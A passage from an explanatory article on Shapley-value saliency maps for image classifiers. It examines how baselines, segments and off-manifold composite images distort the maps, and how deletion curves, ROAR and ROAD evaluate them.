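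Fixed baselines also take little compute because, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, they need only one run of the model per coalition. The SHAP library's image example runs the model 500 times. Averaging over 100 donor images for each coalition instead would take 50,000 runs. The studies described here are only examples, so they don't show what share of researchers use fixed baselines.

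### Do segments help?

Treating groups of pixels as single features makes the inputs more realistic. In the toy image, if every segment consists of whole pairs, no coalition can split a pair, and every splice is a possible image. In a photograph, a segment keeps its local texture, so a known patch of fur still looks like fur.

Using patches instead of single pixels also reduces the number of artificial edges. Wherever a known region borders an absent one, the composite can have an edge that the photograph lacks. If all coalition sizes are equally likely, a third of the borders between features separate a known feature from an absent one on average, because the average of 2p(1 − p) is 1/3, where p is the fraction of features that are known. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 1,512 borders between neighbouring pixels, so about 504 of them separate known from absent pixels. If we cut the same image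 into 16 square patches, there are 24 borders, each seven pixels long. About eight of these separate known from absent patches, so the artificial edges have a total length of about 56 pixels instead of 504.

But segments still depend on one another. Suppose that the 16 patches form eight pairs that have to match, like the left and right parts of a clear sky, and that a donor image never has exactly the right shade. A pair then breaks whenever one patch is known and the other is absent. The probability of a possible image is

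$$\int_0^1\bigl(1-2p(1-p)\bigr)^8\,dp\approx0.13$$

The empty and full coalitions account for 2/17 of this, or about 0.12, so almost all the real splices are still impossible, although each has at most eight mismatches instead of hundreds.

The borders of the segments also cause problems. Square patches cut across objects and leave straight edges and right angles. Prabhakaran and colleagues object that a grid ignores the geometry of the image, and that irregular segments may split one structure or merge several. Segments that closely follow outlines avoid such cuts, but masking them leaves a hole in the shape of the missing object. If we black out a fox along its outline, its silhouette remains. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks can use the shape of a mask as a clue.

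An intact segment can also lose its context. Photographs often show only part of an animal, with the rest hidden by a tree or outside the frame, but they do not show a fox's head floating in flat grey or joined to a kitchen worktop from a donor image. Larger segments keep more of the surroundings together but make the saliency map coarser. If we treat the whole photograph as one segment and use real donor images, there are no splices, but the whole map is a single colour.

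## How do unrealistic inputs change the saliency map?

The Shapley formula treats the model's output for a composite image just like its output for the original photograph. This would be harmless if the model's output for each composite matched its output for plausible pictures with the same known regions, but training does not teach the model to do this, and its outputs for composites distort the map in several ways.

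### Models that agree on every real image

Training fits a model's outputs on real data and can leave its outputs elsewhere undetermined. Take an image of two binary pixels that are always equal: both are 0 or both are 1, with equal probability. Consider two models of this image:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\qquad\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\,(x_1-x_2)$$

On real images x₁ − x₂ is 0, so the models always agree, and no test on real data can tell them apart. The marginal rule also runs them on the splices (1, 0) and (0, 1). For these, f outputs 1 and 0, while g outputs 11 and −10. To explain the output for the image (1, 1), the rule uses the following payoffs:

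| Known pixels | Marginal v(S) for f | Marginal v(S) for g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 6 |
| Second only | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values of the two pixels are 0.5 and 0 for f, but 5.5 and −5 for g. A saliency map of g would show one pixel in deep red and the other in deep blue. The conditional rule gives each pixel 0.25 in both models, because either pixel alone determines the whole image.

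Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a factor as large as 10, but it does not determine the individual weights. Suppose we train a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to output the pixels' common value, using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Since the pixels are always equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum ends up at 1, but their difference stays where it started. If the first weight starts 0.8 above the second, the final weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the marginal Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.05. If it starts 0.8 below, the values are swapped. Two training runs can therefore produce identical predictions and very different maps. A penalty on large weights, which many training procedures include, would gradually shrink the difference.

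Frye and colleagues generalise this using the constraints that define the data manifold. Every constraint equals zero on real data, so adding a multiple of it to one of the model's inputs changes the model's formula without changing its output on the data. With n inputs and n − d constraints, this gives a family of models, which they call an equivalence class, with n(n − d) adjustable numbers. The two-pixel example has one constraint, x₁ − x₂ = 0, and adding ten times this difference to the first input turns f into g. For an MNIST digit, again assuming 16 hidden causes, there are 784 × 768, or about 600,000, adjustable numbers. The conditional rule gives every model in the class the same explanation because it evaluates them only on possible data, whereas the marginal rule can give each a different one.

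Frye and colleagues showed the effect on real data with two nearly equivalent models. They trained a neural network on the records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict, from 13 features, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained the network further, penalising any change in its output when only a person's recorded sex was switched. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, and its accuracy on test data stayed at 85 per cent. Yet the marginal Shapley value of sex, averaged over people, fell to zero, while the conditional values of the two networks remained similar.

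The second network could manage without the column for sex because other features carry the same information. For example, a record that lists someone as a wife reveals her sex. The networks still differed on 1.5 per cent of predictions, and networks can agree on a category while giving it different probabilities. The zero is correct in that switching the entry for sex no longer affects the output. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should show this or the model's use of information about sex. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) warn in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that people can deliberately manipulate an explanation by changing a model only where there are no data.

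This mechanism does not depend on the age or design of the model. When any model's training data satisfy such constraints, they do not fully determine its output on inputs that violate them, although regularisation and the model's architecture limit how much that output can vary.

### Credit arrives late

A model can also behave predictably on composites and still produce an uninformative map. Suppose we cut a photograph into ten segments, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least nine are present and 0 otherwise, because it recognises nothing in a more damaged picture. Whichever segment we add ninth raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each segment is equally likely to be ninth in a random order, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1, and the map is a single colour wherever the object is.

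A real classifier would also need to see the object. Suppose the object fills two segments, and the classifier outputs 1 only if both are present and at least t segments are present in total. A background segment gets the credit only if it arrives in position t and both object segments have come before it. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{t-1}{9}\cdot\frac{t-2}{8}$$

and the two object segments share what is left.

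| Segments needed (t) | Each object segment | Each background segment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All five classifiers give the same output for complete photographs and differ only in how much damage they tolerate, so people who use only complete photographs may never notice the difference. When t is 9, the eight background segments receive 62 per cent of the credit.

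Frye and colleagues found a similar delay with handwritten digits. They trained a simple neural network that classified 98 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly, then explained randomly chosen digits under both rules. For the conditional rule, they used a surrogate, a second network trained to predict the first one's output from partial images. The conditional maps concentrated the credit on the handwritten strokes and on certain blank regions beside them. The marginal maps were generally fainter and spread over the whole area of the digit, although both maps of a digit had the same sum.

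Frye and colleagues also plotted a pixel's average contribution against the size of the coalition it joined. Under the marginal rule, the contributions came mainly from large coalitions, whereas under the conditional rule, pixels contributed even when far fewer others were known. They conclude that the network could make intelligent predictions only when nearly all the pixels came from the original digit. This fits the toy image of paired pixels, in which most of the splices that were possible images took almost all their pixels from one source.

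A sharper map is not necessarily more accurate. The surrogate learns to predict a digit from a few strokes, which the original network never had to do, so some of the early credit under the conditional rule may reflect the surrogate's training data. The plot is better evidence about the marginal rule, because it shows that most of the comparisons in the average contributed little. However, the plot covers only one small network, and a newer classifier that handles missing regions better would be closer to the top of the table.

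### The filling acts as evidence

The filling can also push a model towards a particular answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture and needs a value for every pixel, so they painted the removed patches black. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which turns each patch into a unit called a token, so they could leave out the tokens of the removed patches without filling anything in.

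ResNet-50's predictions on complete photographs were spread roughly evenly over the ImageNet classes. As random patches were blacked out, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Once a quarter of a picture was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content, as measured by WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When tokens were left out of ViT-S's input instead, it usually kept its original prediction or chose a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

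The loss of the hidden content cannot explain all of this. ResNet-50's predictions changed rapidly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. The researchers also blacked out people in photographs from MS-COCO, which can each show several kinds of object. This changed ResNet-50's list of the other objects more than leaving out the corresponding tokens changed ViT-S's list.

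The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information, and that replacing them at random can add some. For example, scattered black squares can look like a crossword. Random removal can therefore change the prediction more than orderly removal would. This matters for Shapley values because their coalitions come from random orders, which usually leave absent segments scattered over the picture.

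Jain and colleagues obtained similar results with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the researchers could still roughly recognise many completely blurred pictures. Using irregular segments instead of squares did not solve the problem either. Very large patches weakened the effect.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the same kind of bias in medical images. They trained a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to detect tumours in brain scans. In one example, the model correctly reported a tumour in the complete scan but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, black patches skewed its predictions towards "healthy", even when they spared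 the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

A calculation shows how such a bias enters the saliency map. Suppose we cut a scan into 16 patches, only one of which contains the tumour. That patch adds 40 percentage points to the predicted probability of a tumour. Each patch we black out also lowers the probability by 2 points, wherever it is. If the model gives the complete scan 90 per cent, it gives an entirely black one 90 − 40 − 32 = 18 per cent.

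Whenever the tumour patch joins a coalition, it adds 40 points for the tumour and 2 for replacing a black patch, so its Shapley value is 42. Each of the other 15 patches shows healthy tissue and has a value of 2, only because it replaces a black patch. Together, these 15 patches receive 30 of the 72 points and appear on the map as weak evidence for a tumour. A doctor might think the model had found something suspicious throughout the scan.

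The filling can also make important pixels look unimportant. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs. If we explain its prediction for a photograph of a dog using a black baseline, hiding the dog may barely lower the dog score, so the dog's pixels receive too little credit. The distortion in the map depends on which class the filling favours.

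Jain and colleagues studied how unrealistic inputs affect LIME, which scores patches by fitting a regression to the model's outputs for images with random patches masked. They explained the same predictions using eight different mask colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches under two different colours agreed hardly more than those of random explanations. Masking the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as masking random patches, because the masking itself changed the predictions.

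These results do not measure how far Shapley values change, but Kernel SHAP is exposed to the same bias because it also fits a regression to outputs for partly hidden images, though with different weights. Sridhar and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they tested both SHAP and LIME. They adjusted the classifier's outputs so that its predictions for masked images better matched those for the complete images. On brain scans, the rankings from both methods then scored better on sufficiency, which measures how well the top-ranked patches alone preserve the model's confidence. This comparison probably overstates the adjustment's benefit, because a model adjusted to keep its predictions when patches are missing should score better on sufficiency even if the ranking of the patches stays the same.

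It is unclear how strongly the bias affects newer classifiers. ResNet-50 dates from 2016 and the vision transformers from 2020. Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only random crops and mirror images as variations. They did not use CutMix, for example, which pastes part of one training image into another. When they retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, its bias fell considerably. A classifier trained on similarly damaged images may therefore be less biased.

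A transformer can still show the bias if absent patches are black. ViT-S did better than ResNet-50 even with black patches, but not as well as it did with the tokens left out, and the tumour classifier was also a transformer. Sridhar and colleagues write that nobody knows how the bias varies with a model's architecture and the variety of its data. They cite a related 2025 paper by Decker and colleagues, but it studies how reliable a model's confidence is on altered inputs, not the skew towards particular classes. Anyone explaining a recent classifier would have to measure the bias for that model and the way absent patches are filled.

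### The baseline colour hides matching features

A fixed baseline also hides any feature that already has the baseline's value. A black baseline, for example, gives every black pixel a Shapley value of zero, however much the model depends on that pixel. A baseline of any other colour does the same to pixels of that colour.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) demonstrated the problem with integrated gradients, a method related to Shapley values that also needs a baseline. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline therefore gets an attribution of zero.

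Sturmfels and colleagues applied the method to Inception V4, a convolutional network with over 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Readers could choose another baseline colour, and pixels of that colour then disappeared from the map, even where they belonged to the main object. In the researchers' medical example, if the baseline for blood sugar is zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets no attribution for it, although that level would be fatal.

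Two segments are enough to show how a baseline moves credit around. Let x₁ be the brightness of a killer whale's white eye patch and x₂ the brightness of its black back, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂) responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, so its output for the whale, (1, 0), is 1. The Shapley values for three baselines are as follows:

| Baseline | White eye patch | Black back | Sum |
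|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The model depends on the contrast between the two segments, but the eye patch gets all the credit with a black baseline, and the back gets it all with a white one. A grey baseline gives them equal credit here because both are equally far from grey. However, it would hide a grey seal, since replacing grey pixels with grey changes little.

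Other baselines have problems too. Sturmfels and colleagues note that a blurred copy favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth areas. In the photograph of the Arctic fox, the whiskers would tend to get more credit than a smooth patch of white fur. A baseline of random noise may match some of the pixels by chance, which leaves artefacts in the map. Giving each pixel the colour furthest from its own avoids matches, but the resulting baseline is close to a photographic negative, which still contains much of the information that is supposed to be absent.

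The killer-whale map came from an older network, but its zeros result from how the attributions are calculated. A newer model's map will have the same zeros if the baseline is the same.

### Why the values still add up

A distorted map passes the most obvious check, which is whether its values add up to the change in output. In any order of arrival, each payoff appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last. For three features this gives

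$$[v(1)-v(\varnothing)]+[v(1,2)-v(1)]+[v(1,2,3)-v(1,2)]=v(1,2,3)-v(\varnothing)$$

For 16 segments, the sum of the Shapley values depends on only two payoffs, the one with every segment present and the one with none. The other 65,534 cancel out whatever the model outputs for them, but they determine how that sum is divided among the segments. Almost all of them come from composite images.

Let e(S) be the payoff we used minus the payoff we wanted. Because Shapley values are linear in the payoff, the errors in the attributions are the Shapley values of the game e, and they add up to e(N) − e(∅). If we wanted the conditional rule but used the marginal one, both terms are zero, so the errors cancel. For the model g, the first pixel receives 5.5 instead of 0.25, which is 5.25 too much, and the second receives −5 instead of 0.25, which is 5.25 too little.

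The choice of a fixed baseline can also change the total, which is why the whale's values summed to 0.75 instead of 1 with a grey baseline. The values still satisfy efficiency, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that the corresponding property of integrated gradients holds for any baseline.

A segment receives the wrong value only if the error in the payoffs changes when the segment joins a coalition. If the filling lowered the output by the same amount for every coalition, including the empty and full ones, no attribution would change. In the tumour example, each added patch shrinks the error by 2 points, so every patch gets 2 points too many.

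### Distortion and sampling noise

A larger sample reduces sampling noise but does not correct the value function. In the two-pixel example, suppose we estimate the first pixel's value for g by repeatedly drawing a random order and a random donor. If the donor is (0, 0), the pixel adds 11 in either order, and if the donor is (1, 1), it adds 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 5.5. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.55 after 100 draws and 0.055 after 10,000. The estimate converges to the marginal value of 5.5 rather than the conditional value of 0.25, so a narrow error bar would only show that we had estimated the marginal value precisely.

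The differences between Frye and colleagues' digit maps are also too large to be noise. The average sampling uncertainty in each map was roughly 0.002 of its largest Shapley value, too small to blur a digit's strokes. Noise is harder to rule out in the comparison of LIME's colours. Each explanation used 1,000 altered images to score 196 patches, and if each colour was tested with a different random selection of hidden patches, some of the disagreement would have occurred even if the colour had stayed the same.

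Checking the sum of the attributions does not measure sampling noise in Shapley values. When the estimate averages over complete feature orders with a fixed baseline, even a single order gives attributions with exactly the right total. Kernel SHAP forces its estimates to have the right total. In integrated gradients, an incorrect sum can show that the calculation used too few points along the line from the baseline to the input, but it cannot show that the baseline was a poor choice.

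Repeating the calculation with a new random seed gives a better idea of the noise. If the map changes noticeably, the sample was too small. If two large samples give similar maps but a different filling changes the map, the difference comes from the value function.

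## How can one tell that a saliency map is wrong?

Nobody knows the true attribution for a real image network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it. A developer whose map highlights the snow behind a fox has no correct map to compare it with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but most of these involve removing pixels, the same step that causes errors in Shapley maps.

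### Data with a known answer

One solution is to generate data in which the cause of each outcome is known in advance. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points, each with 20 numerical features and a hidden switch set to 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of the switch, so they are all near 0 or all near 1. The other 1 per cent are outliers because their first five features are near the opposite value. For example, an outlier might have its first five features near 1 and the other fifteen near 0.

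The researchers trained an isolation forest, which detects outliers by how few random splits of the data are needed to separate them from the other points. It reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then explained its outputs for outliers and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. Under the marginal rule, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.01) and two thirds at the highest (0.15). The conditional rule had a much lower error rate at every noise level. The researchers knew the distribution of the data, so they sampled from it directly for both rules instead of estimating it.

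The errors come from the splices. Suppose a coalition consists of five of the outlier's last fifteen features, all near 0. These five features are not unusual. But about half of the donors have their switch set to 1, and splicing in one of those donors gives five features near 0 and fifteen near 1. The forest may then detect an outlier that the splicing created. Frye and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the forest's outputs for coalitions without the first five features. One explanation gave the seventh feature a larger value than the second, fourth and fifth.

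The criterion is strict, because an explanation counts as wrong if it misplaces even one feature. A random ranking would be right only once in 15,504 attempts, so the marginal explanations still contained a lot of information. The known answer also describes how the data were made, not necessarily how the model works. A detector could find every outlier by comparing just three of the first five features with the rest, and an accurate explanation of that detector would count as wrong.

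The experiment shows that the marginal rule can mislead even when the model is perfectly accurate, but the experiment's error rates do not apply to images. An isolation forest is designed to detect unusual inputs, so splices affect it more directly than they affect a classifier that only distinguishes between animals. But photographs satisfy far more constraints than these 20 features do, so splices violate more constraints in photographs.

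Known answers are harder to construct for images. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses synthetic pictures of birds from which one can remove individual body parts. Removing the beak, for example, gives a complete picture of a beakless bird instead of a bird with a grey square on its face. One can then compare the change in the model's output with the importance that a map gives to the beak. But a beakless bird may still be unfamiliar to the network, and a method that succeeds on synthetic birds may not produce accurate maps for photographs.

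### Removing pixels in order of importance

For real photographs, researchers often remove pixels in the order the map ranks them. A deletion curve starts with the complete picture and shows how the model's output changes as they replace pixels, beginning with the most important. If the map is good, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts with a baseline image and shows how the output changes as they restore pixels in the same order, so a good map should give a large area.

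These curves are supposed to measure faithfulness, which is how well a map describes what the model relies on. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses them to compare attribution methods on image classifiers and on models that answer questions about pictures.

The problem is that both curves depend on the model's outputs for partly removed pictures, just as Shapley values do. Take the killer-whale model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂) again, with x₁ = 1 for the white eye patch and x₂ = 0 for the black back. Suppose one map ranks the eye patch first and another ranks the back first. If we fill removed segments with black, removing the eye patch lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the back changes nothing. If we fill them with white, the reverse happens. The outputs after removing zero, one and two segments are as follows:

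| Filling | Eye patch removed first | Back removed first | Better map on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1, 0, 0 (area 0.25) | 1, 1, 0 (area 0.75) | Eye patch first |
| White | 1, 1, 0 (area 0.75) | 1, 0, 0 (area 0.25) | Back first |
| Mid-grey | 1, 0.5, 0.25 (area 0.56) | 1, 0.5, 0.25 (area 0.56) | Neither |

The same maps score best on the insertion test. A black baseline produces the eye-patch map and a white baseline produces the other map, so each map scores best when the test uses the baseline that produced it.

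A deletion curve may also be steep only because the replacement pixels disrupt the network. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in this way, accuracy was 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliarity of the altered pictures rather than from missing information. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise attributes the fall in a deletion curve to both the removed information and the unfamiliarity of the altered picture.

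The circularity is stronger when a method searches for regions that produce high outputs on masked images. TRACE, one of Gu and colleagues' methods, tries many sets of regions, replaces everything else with a baseline, and keeps the sets with the highest outputs. In one example, starting the ranking from such a set raised the insertion score (the area under the insertion curve) from 0.772 to 0.889. But this kind of search should raise the score whether or not the same regions matter in the complete image.

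Gu and colleagues also tested whether masking could correct models that wrongly reported an object in a picture. Masking corrected 94 per cent of these answers from one model and 96 per cent from another. This is useful evidence about how to repair an answer, but weaker evidence about the cause of the mistake, because a mask can change the answer without removing that cause.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) treat the filling for removed pixels as a separate choice from the test that ranks the maps. They note that fillings range from a mean colour to pictures completed by diffusion models, and that tests with different fillings give contradictory rankings. Rankings also differ depending on whether the most or least important pixels are removed first. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret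 unless its filling and order of removal are reported.

### Training a new network

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to solve the problem of unfamiliar pictures. ROAR computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures that network's accuracy on the altered test images. Since the new network has learned from pictures with the same kind of damage, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information.

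They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

They then evaluated 18 attribution methods on three image datasets, training five networks on each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) did worse than random rankings. These three methods also did no better than a Sobel filter, which finds edges in a picture without using the network. Only methods that average squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture, or measure how much the gradients vary, clearly beat random rankings.

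These 18 methods did not include Kernel SHAP or Deep SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to Deep SHAP on CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Deep SHAP may have ranked many useless pixels highly, but there are two other possible explanations.

One problem with testing a saliency map by removing the highlighted pixels and retraining is that the new network is not the model the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises Arctic foxes only by the snow, and an accurate map highlights the snow. If we remove the snow and train a new network, it can learn to recognise the fox's head instead and remain accurate. The map then gets a poor score even though it was right about the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs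 from the original and that redundant features can keep accuracy high. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible if both networks learn similar features, but the original may have ignored information that the new network needs.

The other reason is that ROAR favours some shapes of map over others.

### Clues in the shape of the hole

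Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that a retrained network can learn the class from the outline of the missing pixels. In their example, a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test removes it and retrains the network. The retrained network can use the position of the hole instead, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives the map a poor score.

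Mutual information describes this precisely. I(A; B) is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, x′ the altered picture and M the mask that marks the removed pixels. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered picture, and it is zero if the hole is plainly visible. In the left-or-right example, with both sides equally likely, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits about the class and the mask contains 1 bit. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy without the object.

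Rong and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network on the masks alone, without any image pixels. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

They make the hole harder to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together, then add a little noise. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this works only for images because it relies on their structure.

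Replacing the mean colour with the new filling changed the rankings. SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of a picture. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients moved from last to first among four related methods. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

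The results with and without retraining also became similar, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the test RemOve And Debias (ROAD). ROAD evaluated one method in 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. Since it uses the original network, the objection about testing a different model no longer applies. However, large filled areas are still blurred in a way that real photographs seldom are. The agreement between the two versions of the test also does not show that either is correct, since they may share a bias.

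In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) use another way to stop a network from inferring labels from the shapes of the removed regions. They train one evaluation network on randomly masked inputs and use it for every attribution method. Random masking prepares the network for partly masked inputs, and because it never trains on any method's masks, it cannot learn to associate their shapes with labels. But it is trained to predict the true labels, so its scores describe the information in the data more than the behaviour of the original classifier.

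Jethani and colleagues also found that maps for a chosen class, including those from SHAP, rank evidence against that class low. Keeping only the top-ranked features can therefore make the class look more likely than the complete input does. In their example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could raise a patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55 to 80 per cent. If the maker of the map chooses the true label as the class, this inflates the map's score.

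### A bias towards smooth maps

The study that tested Deep SHAP also reported that smooth maps did well under ROAR. Smoothing the maps from its own method raised their scores to match those of its best competitors. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this more widely by blurring the maps from several methods on three image datasets and removing 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, although some of the differences were small.

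Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network, and a better score does not necessarily mean that the map describes the network better. Song and colleagues prove this with an image of two independent binary pixels, where the label is the value of the first. Suppose a map correctly shows that a poorly trained network uses the second pixel. ROAR removes that pixel, and a new network can still predict the label perfectly from the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest, whichever pixel the network uses, gets a better score because the new network can then do no better than chance.

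They also compared two ways of removing half of the pixels at random from photographs of birds. Retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy when the pixels were removed one by one, but 28 per cent when they were removed as a single rectangle. Neither method used any information about a network. Scattered missing pixels can be guessed from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole head or wing.

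Scattered pixel-level attributions would score badly even if they were accurate, which makes Deep SHAP's poor result harder to interpret. Comparing a Shapley map of single pixels with one of large segments is also unfair, because removing segments takes out compact areas. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' smoothness along with their ROAR scores.

### Maps that please viewers

People who judge a map by looking at it tend to find it plausible if it traces the object, but a plausible map need not be faithful. A Sobel filter can draw a clear outline of a fox without any access to the classifier. If a classifier recognises foxes by the snow around them, a faithful map highlights the snow and may look like a mistake.

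Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, studied why some maps look better than others. Their hypothesis involves the tangent space of the data manifold at an image, the set of small changes that keep the image realistic. For a handwritten digit, one such change might be a slightly thicker or more slanted stroke. A map has one number per pixel, so one can split it into a part that lies in the tangent space and a remainder at right angles to it. Bordt and colleagues measured alignment as the length of the first part divided by the length of the whole map. For a random map this is about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the number of pixels. Their digits had k = 10 and d = 1,024, which gives about 0.1.

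People compared the two parts of the maps for these digits, and in all 580 judgements they found the part in the tangent space easier to relate to the picture. When they compared complete maps of the same digit, they preferred the better-aligned one by 315 judgements to 143. On CIFAR-10, they judged by 217 to 36 that the method with better-aligned maps highlighted the object more clearly.

Bordt and colleagues see the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that aligned maps also explain more. But the participants judged whether a map highlighted the object, not whether the network used it. Splitting a digit's map into the parts inside and outside the tangent space also requires only the map and the data manifold. Removing the outside part should make even a map of pure noise look more like strokes, although such a map contains no information about the network. Bordt and colleagues do not claim that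 any existing method gives good explanations.

Alignment can sometimes reflect a real difference between networks. When Bordt and colleagues trained a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, the average alignment of its gradients on digits rose from 0.31 to 0.68. The maps became clearer because the network itself had changed. But nobody can tell from the appearance of a single map whether its structure comes from the network, the picture or the attribution method. This is also true of the sharper digit maps that Frye and colleagues produced with the conditional rule.

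In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for maps that merely trace the picture by randomising the network's weights and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network has learned. A Shapley map should usually pass, whatever is used to fill in the removed pixels, because its values come from the network's outputs, and randomising the weights changes those outputs for composite pictures as well as real ones. Passing therefore gives little reason to trust the value function.

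## Is it a mistake to test a model on inputs that cannot occur?

Some researchers think the marginal rule is correct even when features are dependent, and that it is acceptable to explain a model by running it on impossible inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this view with a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They think the right target is the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation to the conditional expectation.

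### The causal defence

Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's inputs cause its output. This concerns only the program. Snow does not turn an animal into an Arctic fox, but the pixels that a classifier receives do determine the number it returns.
2. An attribution should measure what happens when someone sets an input to a value, not what one can infer from seeing that value.
3. Setting some inputs leaves the distribution of the others unchanged.

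The model for lung capacity shows the difference between observing a feature's value and setting it. If we see that a girl is six, we can infer that she is short. But if someone types 6 into the age field of a form, the height field stays the same. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the real features of a person or object from the inputs that the program receives. A child's real height depends on her age, but we can set the two inputs separately.

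In the notation of Judea Pearl, whose theory of causality they use, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features in S to their values. If the premises hold, the expected output after this intervention is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

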